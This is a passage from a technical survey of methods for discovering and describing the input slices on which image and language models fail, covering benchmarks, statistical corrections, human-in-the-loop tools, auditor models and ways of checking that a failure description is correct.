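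To score the methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from over 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 error slices. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching image regions to these slices and to 21 more for image segmentation. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted version of FACTS, a clustering method.

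GH-ESD also needed far fewer descriptions. It returned 102 slices, of which a language model judged 74% relevant to the known ones, while HiBug2 returned 3,666, of which 36% were relevant. Combinations of tags cannot fully express slices such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". However, the benchmark probably favours GH-ESD, because the same team defined the benchmark's slices as sentences of this kind. The team also replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with correct ones, which made the task easier by removing unrelated errors.

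Proposing descriptions first does not guarantee a better result on simpler problems. In the original tests, LADDER had a higher precision-at-10 than the clustering methods Domino and FACTS. When Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on Waterbirds, LADDER scored 0.86, while Domino, FACTS and GH-ESD all scored 1.00. Waterbirds has one strong and visible spurious cue, the background, which a clustering method can find easily.

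### Scoring the sentences themselves

Precision-at-10 measures whether a method finds the right images, so a method can score well even if its descriptions are useless. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, make the sentences the thing to evaluate. From a fixed set of sentences 𝒮, the correct answers are

𝒮* = { s in 𝒮 : accuracy on images that fit s < average accuracy − β }

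The margin β sets how serious a failure has to be to count. This definition puts the description first, because it requires measuring the model on the images that fit each sentence. The team's own search methods instead start by clustering the images on which the model is unsure, then choose sentences that fit a difficult cluster better than the nearest easy one. They can therefore work without correct labels.

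Four measures compare the chosen sentences with 𝒮*:

- The **average hardness ratio** is the share of the sentences chosen for a cluster that belong to 𝒮*, averaged over the clusters.
- The **average coverage ratio** is the share of images in a cluster that a chosen sentence fits, averaged in the same way.
- The **true positive rate** is the share of 𝒮* that the method found.
- The **Jaccard index** divides the number of sentences found correctly by the number that are in 𝒮*, in the output, or in both.

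If 𝒮* has ten sentences and a method returns eight, four of which are correct, the true positive rate is 0.40 and the Jaccard index is 4/14, or 0.29.

The measures can identify descriptions that are accurate but don't explain failures. Csurka and colleagues took a model trained on street scenes in clear daylight and tested it on images taken in bad weather and at night. Several methods returned "taken in a foggy weather" and "taken in a rainy weather". Many of the images showed fog or rain, but the model's performance on them was not low enough to count as a failure. A developer who read only the descriptions might have collected foggy images unnecessarily.

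The scores also depend on the sentence set. One set written by a language model contained "mesmerizing moonlight", "enigmatic night" and other synonyms for "taken at night". The methods could return only three sentences per cluster, so they missed most of the synonyms and had a low true positive rate, although one would have been enough.

### Letting a person steer the search

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets a person choose which descriptions to test. The user types a topic such as "stop sign". CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the internet, and the tool runs the model on them. The user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the topic's embedding with those of up to three marked pictures, preferably failures, to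 find similar pictures. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, for example by listing conditions that make a stop sign hard to see.

In a study, 40 people with training in machine learning tested commercial and research models for 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool, and again with a version that only searched for the typed words. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. For example, Google's Cloud Vision service missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and an ImageNet classifier, ViT-H/14, tended to label images containing a kitchen countertop as microwaves.

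Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with two versions of Domino, which used different language tools to write the descriptions. For each description, they collected 50 new images that fit it and measured how often the model failed:

| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a [class]" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, filled templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
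| Domino, captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These averages leave out Domino's unusable descriptions, which were nonsensical or did not mention the class, such as "a photo of setup by banana". Such descriptions made up 61.6% of the total with templates and 33.3% with the captioning model.

The comparison somewhat favours AdaVision because the new images came from LAION-5B, where AdaVision's users had searched for failures, while Domino had only the mistakes on ImageNet's validation images. Strong models make few mistakes on those images, which is a reason to search a larger collection. AdaVision's results also depend on what the user thinks to try, and CLIP retrieves medical and satellite images less reliably.

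### Enumerating prompts for image generators

A text-to-image model can produce test images for any description, so a search does not need an existing image collection. FailureAtlas uses this to search combinations of named things and attributes. With at most two attributes per prompt, there are about 7.36 million possible prompts, and testing them all at 25 images each would require 184 million images.

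Skipping longer versions of prompts that already fail makes the search feasible. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this left 439,467 prompts to test, including only 4.2% of those with two attributes. The program found 247,430 error slices, but the search still needed about 11 million images.

HiBug2's pruning is safe because adding attributes to a slice can never increase the number of images in it. FailureAtlas relies on the assumption that adding attributes makes a prompt harder, which is not always true, since a model may draw "a red strawberry" more reliably than "a strawberry". Chen and colleagues consider such cases rare and point out that the shorter prompt is still a real failure.

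During the search, a small network also learns to predict which prompts will fail, and the program tests those first. This finds error slices roughly twice as fast. Among prompts with two attributes, the program found 50,000 error slices in about 65,000 tests, so a developer who wants only a sample can stop early.

Errors by the vision-language model that checks the images probably inflate the total. Its answers matched people's for 96% of things but only about 85% of attributes. Even if a generator drew every image correctly for a prompt with one attribute, the checker would accept only about 90% of the answers. That is close to the 80% threshold below which a prompt counts as an error slice, so a perfect generator could appear to fail on attributes where the checker is especially inaccurate.

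The team also compared the failures with a sample of the training data. The things and attributes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew badly were rarer on average, but some, such as badminton, were fairly common. Missing data can therefore explain only some of the failures.

### The cost of testing many descriptions

When thousands of descriptions are tested, some will appear to cause failures by chance. Suppose a developer has 20 attributes with five possible values each. Choosing three attributes (1,140 ways) and assigning their values (125 ways) gives 142,500 descriptions. Even if none of them affected the model, a statistical test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 7,100. Because the descriptions overlap, the false positives will tend to come in related groups, but their expected number stays the same.

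Requiring a fixed drop in accuracy does not prevent false alarms when slices are small. HiBug2 accepts slices of ten images with a drop of 20 points. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, an ordinary slice of ten images has about a 5% chance of containing the five errors needed to qualify. PRIME is much stricter, requiring 30 images and a drop of 30 points. For a class with 86% accuracy, about one in 70,000 slices of 30 images would meet this requirement by chance. But PRIME may examine millions of combinations, so false alarms are still possible.

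The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but each description then has to pass at a level of 0.00000035. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the descriptions it accepts. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

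p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k / m

It then accepts the first k descriptions. If it accepts 1,000, on average at most about 50 should be false. The standard guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Zhang and colleagues tried this correction on a version of GH-ESD that measures the trend by rank correlation, and report that the results remained stable.

Alternatively, the developer can search one set of images, choose the best candidates, and test only those on fresh images. With 100 candidates, even Bonferroni's correction requires a level of only 0.0005. The table shows the difference for a slice of 30 images from a class with 90% accuracy, where three errors would be normal. The last column gives the chance of detecting a slice whose true accuracy is 70%:

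| Rule | Errors needed out of 30 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test, no correction | 7 | 84% |
| Bonferroni, 142,500 descriptions | 14 | 4% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 1,000 accepted | 11 | 27% |
| Bonferroni on fresh images, 100 candidates | 10 | 41% |

The figure for fresh images applies only if the slice was among the 100 candidates. Larger slices help under every rule, which is a good reason to collect more images of a suspected failure before deciding.

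Testing on fresh images also gives a better estimate of the accuracy drop. A search selects slices with low accuracy, which for some of them is partly due to chance, so their accuracy tends to rise on new images. However, 86% of PRIME's 132 combinations on Living17 still showed a drop of at least 25 points on images that the search had not used.

The same precaution applies when a language model or a person proposes only a few descriptions. If they have already seen the errors, as in LADDER and AdaVision, they have in effect rejected many other descriptions without counting them. Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many there were, which is impossible here, but testing the chosen description on new images can still show whether it holds.

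## Describing the failures of language and vision-language models

An image classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, but a language model can phrase an answer in many ways, so a judge has to decide which answers count as errors. The judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes can end up in the failure descriptions, just as the checking model's mistakes probably inflated FailureAtlas's total. Developers also have more freedom in testing language models, because they can generate new questions at will. The cause of an error may be a skill that the question requires, rather than a visible object in the input.

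In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal lies further north, and it answered Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, although Paris lies slightly further north. The model may associate north with cold. "Questions about geography" would be far too broad a description of this failure. "Comparing the latitudes of two cities when the colder one lies further south" would be more useful, although two examples are not enough to confirm it.

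### Content and skill

A description of a model's failures can refer to the content of the input, such as "questions about contract law", or to the skill the model needs to answer, such as "multi-step arithmetic". A reader can usually check a description of content by looking at the input alone.

The skills a question requires are harder to identify than its content. One student may solve a geometry problem with trigonometry and another with coordinates, so the skill label includes a guess about the method. Most questions also require several skills, and a wrong answer does not show which one the model lacked. But describing failures by skill can group those that have no topic in common, and it gives a developer an idea of what to train the model on. Users may find descriptions of content more helpful, because they can recognise a question about contract law before they ask it.

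### A tree of skills

On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that require analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, look for such differences by arranging a benchmark's questions in a tree:

1. **Label.** A language model writes a phrase for the skill that each question requires, leaving out the question's specific content.
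2. **Embed.** A second model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. **Cluster.** A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again, until every branch ends in a single question.
4. **Describe.** Starting from the bottom, a language model summarises the skills of each group's subgroups in one phrase.

EvalTree then produces a weakness profile, a list of the skills on which a model's accuracy is significantly below a user-chosen threshold τ. Suppose τ is 60% and the model solves 17 of the 40 questions in a group. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would solve 17 or fewer only about 1.9% of the time, so the group's accuracy is significantly below τ at the 5% level. Solving four of ten questions is a lower accuracy, but the same model would do that badly 17% of the time, so the result is not significant.

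A broad group enters the profile only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also pass. For example, a model may do badly on algebra overall because it fails at abstract algebra, even though it handles basic operations well. In that case, the program moves down the tree instead of reporting "algebra".

Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests, which can produce false alarms, and they suggest choosing τ to allow for this. But when they checked the weak groups on new questions, accuracy was generally below the threshold.

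They also compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff gives a language model samples of failed and solved questions and prompts it to list possible weaknesses. QualEval uses a language model to write a single list of skills and assigns the questions to them. On MATH and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the models performed worse on the weaknesses EvalTree identified than on those from the other methods. To find 20 weaknesses, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree, and QualEval about 8 times as much. They also tested whether the methods recover known weaknesses, and used the profiles to choose training data.

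For open-ended answers, a weakness profile may reveal a problem with the judge. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In a group of requests about ethical and sensitive communication, two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. A developer who treated GPT-4's low ranking as a weakness to fix might have trained it to produce more toxic answers.

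### Choosing the groups by model behaviour

EvalTree builds its tree without using the models' answers. Questions with similar skill labels may differ greatly in difficulty, so a group can mix questions that a model answers easily with others it cannot solve. *TIDE* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) instead uses the results of several models to divide the questions.

At each point in the tree, a language model reads the questions and their correct answers and proposes ten ways to sort them, for example by topic or by number of reasoning steps. It does not see the tested models' answers. It then sorts the questions in each of these ways, and the program keeps the division with the highest score:

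score = [α · (fall in variance within each model) + (1 − α) · (rise in spread between models)] × balance

The first term is high when each model's results become more uniform within the groups, and the second is high when the groups reveal differences between the models. TIDE weights the two terms equally. The balance factor penalises divisions that include a very small group.

Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the variance is the accuracy times the error rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Sorting the questions by topic gives two groups of 100 with 70% accuracy each, so the variance stays at 0.21 and the gain is zero. Sorting them by the size of the numbers gives two groups of 100 with 95% and 45% accuracy. Their variances are 0.0475 and 0.2475, which average 0.1475, so the gain is 0.0625. TIDE would choose the second division because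 the size of the numbers is more closely related to the model's errors.

Chen and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks. For each benchmark, they built the tree on 1,500 questions and used another 1,500 to measure how far accuracy in the weak groups fell below the overall score. The table gives the drop in percentage points, averaged over the five models:

| Benchmark | EvalTree | TIDE |
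|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 14.4 | 24.8 |
| DROP (reading with calculation) | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 1.6 | 14.8 |

TIDE found the largest drop of the five methods tested in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 on BBQ, where QualEval found a slightly larger drop, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro, where EvalTree found a drop of 12.1 points and TIDE only 1.4. That gap explains why EvalTree has the higher average on MMLU-Pro.

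Using the models' results seems to matter most. When the program chose at random among the proposed divisions, the drop shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5. TIDE also had more information than EvalTree, because its tree used the scores of all five models.

The order of the weak groups, from worst to least bad, was usually similar on the new questions, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 1.00. But the default settings require at least 100 questions per group, so a tree built on 1,500 questions has at most 15 final groups. A high correlation among so few groups is only moderate evidence that the order is stable.

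TIDE can also show where two models differ. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% and 86.2% on MMLU-Pro, but 61.9% and 81.0% on questions about anatomical structure. On DROP, GPT-5.4 scored within 0.7 points of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, overall but 41.2 points lower on calculations with large numbers. These are the largest gaps among several groups, so some may shrink on new questions. The team has not tested TIDE on open-ended writing or long conversations.

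*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) relies on the models' results even more heavily than TIDE does. TIDE starts with divisions that a language model can describe, while FailureScope groups the tasks by which models fail them before naming the groups. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, with results from 18 models, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed. FailureScope clusters these tasks using each model's result on the task and an embedding of the task's text, which gets much less weight. A language model then names each cluster from five examples.

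This produced 25 clusters, most of which mix tasks from different benchmarks, such as science questions and mathematics problems. The tasks in a mixed cluster may require the same skill, but they may also be grouped only because they are equally hard. In addition, 55% of the results were missing, and Saban filled them in with each model's average. The pattern for three of the six benchmarks therefore depends on only six models.

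The clusters can still help a developer test a new model with few tasks. Saban left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the other 17, and tried to rank the left-out model's weaknesses from a small sample of tasks. Kendall's τ measured the agreement between rankings; it is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 50 tasks, τ was 0.81 when the tasks were spread over the clusters, 0.64 when they were spread over the benchmarks, and 0.34 when they were chosen at random. The comparison favours FailureScope, because the ranking to be recovered is of FailureScope's own clusters. The advantage also disappeared with 100 tasks.

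Grouping by results works least well when every model fails. In a second experiment, with 363 conversation tasks and five models, all five models failed every task in one cluster of 162. Saban interprets this as a collapse in long conversations, since most of these tasks came after six turns. But the cluster mixes ambiguous requests, formatting rules and accumulating constraints, and identical results cannot distinguish between these possible causes.

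### Asking a person to label a few examples

A person can often recognise a shared mistake in a few examples but does not have time to read thousands. In active slice discovery, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the program chooses which examples the person should read:

1. The person marks a few examples as belonging to the slice or not.
2. A small classifier learns to recognise the slice from these labels.
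3. The program selects an example on which the classifier is unsure, and the person labels it.
4. The classifier learns from the enlarged set, and the process repeats.

The team tested this with online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, using internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these autoencoders to separate features that overlap because of superposition, hoping each will have a recognisable meaning.

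For the slice of comments with the reaction "disagree", the results were:

| Input to the classifier | Type of classifier | Best accuracy | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | Linear SVM | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Autoencoder features | Linear SVM | 83.0% | 1,000 |
| Ordinary activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Autoencoder features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |

The autoencoder features helped the simple classifier, but a neural network with ordinary activations did best and needed the fewest labels. The network required careful tuning, so the simple classifier with autoencoder features may still appeal to a developer with little time. The classifiers did better on slices about women or Christians, which have characteristic vocabulary, than on slices based on readers' reactions.

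The accuracy measures how well the classifier recognises comments from a slice that people had defined in advance. It does not show that a language model fails on these comments. The autoencoder features served only as input to the classifier, so the experiment does not show whether their meanings could provide a description.

Edisa, an earlier method for text from *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023), also uses people's help, but to train a better classifier. According to Zhang and colleagues, it finds groups of error-prone examples without slice labels, then asks people for the correct answers to selected examples.

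### Comparing failures with similar successes

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions instead of sorting existing ones. The search starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. In a broad search, a language model reads examples of earlier questions and writes one on a different topic. In a narrow search, it changes details of a single question, such as the people or quantities involved. The language model can run Python code and search the web to work out the correct answer. GPT-5.2 then judges the tested model's answer against this reference.

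ProbeLLM has to choose between questions that have already led to many failures and those it has hardly explored. It gives each candidate v the score

score(v) = failures(v) / tries(v) + β · √( log tries(parent) / tries(v) )

where "tries" counts the new questions generated from a candidate or its descendants, "failures" counts those that the model got wrong, and the parent is the question from which v came. The second term is large for candidates with few tries. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has 12 tries. A candidate with six failures in ten tries scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, while one with a single failure in two tries scores 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06. ProbeLLM explores the second further, although its failure rate is lower so far.

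The program then turns the failures into descriptions:

1. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one.
2. An embedding model embeds the question together with this description of the error.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the failures and leaves out those that fit nowhere.
4. For each cluster, the program selects a few typical failures from the centre and some from the edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the model answered correctly.
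5. A language model reads this selection and describes what the failures have in common.

Including the error in the embedding helps separate different mistakes on the same topic. For example, a model may use the wrong formula on one chemistry question and miscalculate on another with almost identical content.

Comparing failures with similar successes narrows down the description. Suppose a model fails on three questions about the mass of a product in a chemical reaction. All three involve converting units and have one ingredient that runs out before the others. The failures alone could be explained by the chemistry, the unit conversion or the ingredient that runs out. If the model succeeds on a similar question with the same conversion but plenty of every ingredient, the first two explanations become less likely. A success on an unrelated history question would not help to choose between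 them. Domino and LADDER also use contrast, but they compare averages over many images, and these averages may differ in several ways unrelated to the error.

The most similar success may still differ from the failure in more than one way, because ProbeLLM picks it from the questions it has already generated. To confirm the explanation, one would have to change only the amount of the ingredient and ask the question again.

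ProbeLLM found 19 clusters of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 from existing benchmarks. It did not assign 37% of the failures to any cluster, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier search methods. GPT-5.2, a newer model, had narrower weaknesses. One of its clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of certain spectroscopic measurements.

People who checked samples of the output considered 93.6% of the questions answerable and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with the judge in every case. On average, they rated the descriptions 4.3 for faithfulness, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness, apparently out of 5. These ratings are for the whole method and do not measure the effect of the similar successes separately.

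Wrong reference answers matter more for strong models. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 failed on 29% of the generated questions. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong, as in the human check, these errors could account for up to about a fifth of those failures. Open-ended tasks would be harder to test, because ProbeLLM needs questions with a definite correct answer.

### Training a model to find failures

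A search program can also learn which questions a particular model gets wrong. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, train such a program, called an auditor, for models that answer questions about images. Their method, AuditDM, starts with Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, and works as follows:

1. The auditor looks at an image and writes a question about it. It can also write a caption for a new image or an instruction for editing the existing one, which an image generator carries out.
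2. The tested model and a group of other models answer the question.
3. A judge compares the answers. The auditor receives a reward of 1 if the tested model's answer differs in meaning from the others' and 0 if it does not.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the auditor more likely to produce questions and images that earn a reward.

The method treats the other models' consensus as correct, so nobody has to supply correct answers. This assumes that a question makes sense if the other models agree on its answer, and that the tested model is rarely the only one to be right.

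In a test, the auditor produced 20,000 question-image pairs for PaliGemma2-3B, and 91.1% of them led to a confirmed error, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers for this comparison, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed.

The team also checked 1,000 disagreements between a tested model and the group by hand. The tested model was wrong in 81.3% of them. In 11.5%, the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, and in 7.2%, the image did not contain the answer. These results are hard to reconcile with the 91.1% figure. If almost a fifth of the disagreements are not real errors, fewer than 81.3% of all pairs should reveal one. The settings may have differed, or Gemini and GPT-5 may have agreed on answers to questions that had no single correct answer. The hand-checked figure is the safer guide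 to how often a disagreement reveals a real error.

Gemma3 then summarises why each failure happened and assigns it to a category. PaliGemma2-3B had particular trouble with world knowledge, reading clocks and comparing sizes. The 28B version did worse than the 3B model at counting, recognising colours and avoiding invented details. These categories describe skills, but the edited images can also show which content causes a failure. In some cases, a small edit to an object unrelated to the question changed the 28B model's answer but not the 3B model's. Liu and colleagues also used the auditor's examples as training data.

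An auditor that earns a reward for every error has little reason to look for new kinds of error. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, therefore reward variety as well. Their questioner, a vision-language model, writes questions about everyday photos, and a larger model checks the questions and answers. The reward for each question is

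R = a · (new meaning + new wording) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the tested model answers correctly. A question earns a positive reward only if it is valid and the model gets it wrong, and an invalid question is penalized. "New meaning" is high when the question differs from earlier failures on the same image, and "new wording" is high when few earlier questions began with the same two words. The constants a and b set the size of the reward and the penalty.

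Without the two terms for variety, the questioner's questions made the model fail more often, 66.7% of the time instead of 47.6%, but they repeated a few types, such as those starting with "How many", and covered only 108 skills instead of 126. A high failure rate can therefore mean that a search keeps finding the same weakness.

When the questioner was trained with the full reward, the tested model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed on 47.6% of the valid questions. It failed on 39.9% of those from ConMe, the best method without reinforcement learning. The paper's conclusion also reports 16% more failures than the best baseline, 126 against 109, but these numbers count the distinct skills that the questions required, not failures. A skill counts if more than 20 questions require it, even if the model answers all of them correctly. The baseline with 109 skills was the same questioner without training.

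For the final evaluation, Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, which had played no part in the training, and collected five human judgements per example. People agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 decisions about whether a question was valid, and on 75% of 1,200 decisions about whether the answer was wrong. The team considers this strong agreement, but people disputed a quarter of the verdicts on answers. Random errors would affect all the methods similarly, but the errors could favour the trained questioner if its more complicated questions are also harder to judge. One example asks for a traffic light to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, which some people might also find confusing.

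To describe the failures, the team had a vision-language model list the skills each question requires, then clustered and named these skills. Recognising signs remained difficult for larger models. With the same small questioner, the failure rate on sign questions was 57.5% for the 3B model and 49.9% for a newer 8B model, while the rate on questions about spotting small differences fell from 58.2% to 12.2%. A larger model seems to fix some weaknesses but not others. However, each question required 3.3 skills on average, so a failure on a sign question may be due to counting or spatial reasoning instead. Testing sign recognition separately would require simpler questions about the same signs.

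## Checking that a description is correct

A failure description, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person, is a hypothesis until someone tests the model on new inputs that fit it. Johnson and colleagues compare the accuracy on such inputs with the accuracy on the whole class:

performance gap = accuracy on the class − accuracy on the inputs that fit the description

The description counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold τ of 20 percentage points. Suppose a detector finds 76% of all airplanes but only 50% of those photographed at night. The gap is 26 points, so "airplanes at night" counts as correct. If the detector found 65% of the airplanes photographed at night, the gap would be 11 points and the description would not count as correct. A developer might choose a lower threshold where mistakes are dangerous.

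The new inputs have to include ones the model gets right, so the people who select them should not know the model's answers. Johnson and colleagues selected images without seeing the model's error rate on them or which algorithm had led to the description. They also wrote rules for borderline cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", an image had to show at least one person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food.

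As in the search for candidate descriptions, small samples and large numbers of tests can produce false alarms.

### Why a neat slice can mislead

This test is needed even when the images in a slice clearly belong together. For example, a detector might find 70% of all trains and also 70% of the 200 trains standing in a station. The performance gap is zero, but those 200 photos still contain 60 errors. A slice discovery method that preferentially selects errors may display 20 of them, and a developer who sees only those 20 missed trains could wrongly conclude that stations cause the failures.

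*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. In it, a model correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people, but a method that returns only the misclassified 10% makes the model's accuracy on such images look like zero.

Asking people whether they like the slices cannot show whether the descriptions are correct. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor, and all four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, including coherence and insight. The participants judged insight partly by whether a slice matched their expectations of where a model would fail, so a plausible but wrong description could have done well.

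### How often people describe failures correctly

Johnson and colleagues tested how often people describe slices correctly after looking at them. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they produced four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot, and four by randomly sampling the model's errors. PlaneSpot is a clustering method that uses the tested model's own embeddings.

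The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them, and wrote one description per slice. This gave 180 descriptions, three for every slice. The team could test 136 of them, because it found fewer than 15 matching images for each of the other 44.

Of the testable descriptions, 35% were correct when people had looked at random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The analysis seems to treat the descriptions as independent, although each participant wrote several, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

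Coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. Participants marked which of the 20 images in each slice matched their description. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of matching images correlated at only 0.06 with correctness and 0.08 with the size of the gap. When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

The participants also often disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and three different descriptions for 30%. For one slice where they agreed, all three described broccoli on pizza. Asking several people to describe a slice can therefore produce more hypotheses to test, but researchers should not assume that one person's description is the obvious one.

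### Finding inputs that fit

The percentages also depend on how the team found new images. It used CLIP to rank the images of each class by their similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched it. But CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Comparing images found with CLIP to the whole class could therefore have hidden a real gap, so for the main results the team compared them with another sample found with CLIP.

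The team also tried two alternatives. One kept the same search but used the whole class for comparison. The other searched for images that fitted the description better than they fitted the name of the class, and again compared them with the whole class. The table shows the share of correct descriptions:

| Search and comparison | All | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, CLIP sample of the class | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
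| Ordinary search, whole class | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Contrastive search, whole class | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino ranked first and random errors last every time, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on images that actually matched the descriptions was 47% with the ordinary search and 30% with the contrastive search. This 17-point difference is almost as large as the threshold for counting a description as correct.

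Letting the user adjust the search can introduce another bias. In *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for inspecting slices, an expert searched for cars in snowy weather and moved a slider until the slice included five false alarms and eight missed cars. The reported precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 imply only three correct detections. Because the expert set the boundary to include errors, these figures do not measure how well the detector works in snow.

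For text, a language model can check every input, which avoids the sampling problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a toxicity classifier that may wrongly flag comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses a comment that refers only to the government of Turkey or Saudi Arabia. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, turns the description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for each comment. Processing 6,000 comments cost about $1.70 with the most accurate automatic setting, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

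SemSlicer was tested on 26 slices that already had labels. With those labels, Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference in accuracy would be if slice membership had no effect, found that accuracy was significantly below average on seven slices. With SemSlicer's labels, the test found the same seven and one false positive, a set of test comments about gay people. The classifier's real accuracy on those comments was 70.6%, slightly above average, but SemSlicer wrongly included enough other comments to lower the measured accuracy to 63.8%.

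A statistically significant difference may still be too small to count as a failure under the 20-point rule. On real online comments, accuracy was 87.3% for comments about women and 93.5% overall. The difference was significant because the sample was large, but it was only about six points.

Looking at the matching inputs can also show that the description needs to change. A researcher using SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words such as "he" or "she". The researcher was interested in power imbalance between genders, so the team searched again with that description.

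Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automate this kind of revision by searching for counterexamples:

1. A language model reads captions of 15 examples inside a group and 5 outside it, then describes what sets the group apart.
2. The program finds the example outside the group that fits the description best and the one inside that fits it worst.
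3. The language model revises the description with these two examples added, and the process repeats.

One group consisted of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not that there were no cars. The program then found a busy city street at night, and after two rounds the description included "uncongested". In a test on COCO, giving the language model examples from outside the group helped it answer "apple" instead of "fruit", while further rounds added little. The procedure makes the description fit the group better, but the developer still has to measure the performance gap.

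### Tests with planted failures

The performance gap shows whether a given description is correct, but not how many failures a method has missed. To measure that, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains networks to recognise squares. It plants failures by mislabelling every training picture with a certain combination of features, such as a square together with a blue circle, while keeping the test labels correct. Domino's benchmark also used planted failures, but Plumb and colleagues wanted to know all of a model's error slices.

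One evaluation used 100 networks, each trained with one to three planted slices, which are groups of inputs on which the network is made to fail. Accuracy was close to zero inside these slices and about 99% outside them, so other, unknown slices are unlikely.

A group returned by a method belongs to a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. The method has found the slice if the groups belonging to it together contain at least 80% of the slice's images. For example, if a planted slice has 100 images and two groups of 50 contain 45 and 40 of them with no overlap, both groups belong to the slice and together contain 85% of it, so the method has found it. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted slice.

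The team also introduced PlaneSpot, which works as follows:

1. Compress the tested model's embedding of each image to two numbers, because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions.
2. Add the model's confidence in the correct class as a third number.
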